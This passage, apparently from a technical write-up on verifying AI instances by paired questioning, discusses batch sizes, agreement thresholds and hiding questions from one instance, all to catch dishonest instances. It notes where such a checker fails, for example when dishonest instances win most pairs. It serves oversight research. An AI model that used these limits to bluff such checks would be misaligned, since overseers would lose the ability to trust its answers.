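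The larger number covers strategies that win or lose each batch as a whole. Against such a strategy, a batch of 20 pairs gives no more evidence than a single pair, so batching lowers the cost of each question but can waste 19 of every 20. With a separate context for every question, 111 pairs would give the same guarantee.

A threshold on the average also allows for honest mistakes. Two honest instances that agree on 85% of ambiguous items would usually pass a threshold of 75%, but would almost never agree on every item in a batch. This works only if honest instances score higher than v. If dishonest instances could win 90% of the pairs, no threshold on the average would separate them from honest ones, and the checker would first need questions that are harder to bluff.

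A checker could also hide some of the questions from one instance, as in Feige and Kilian's miss-match form, although this makes each pair easier to pass.
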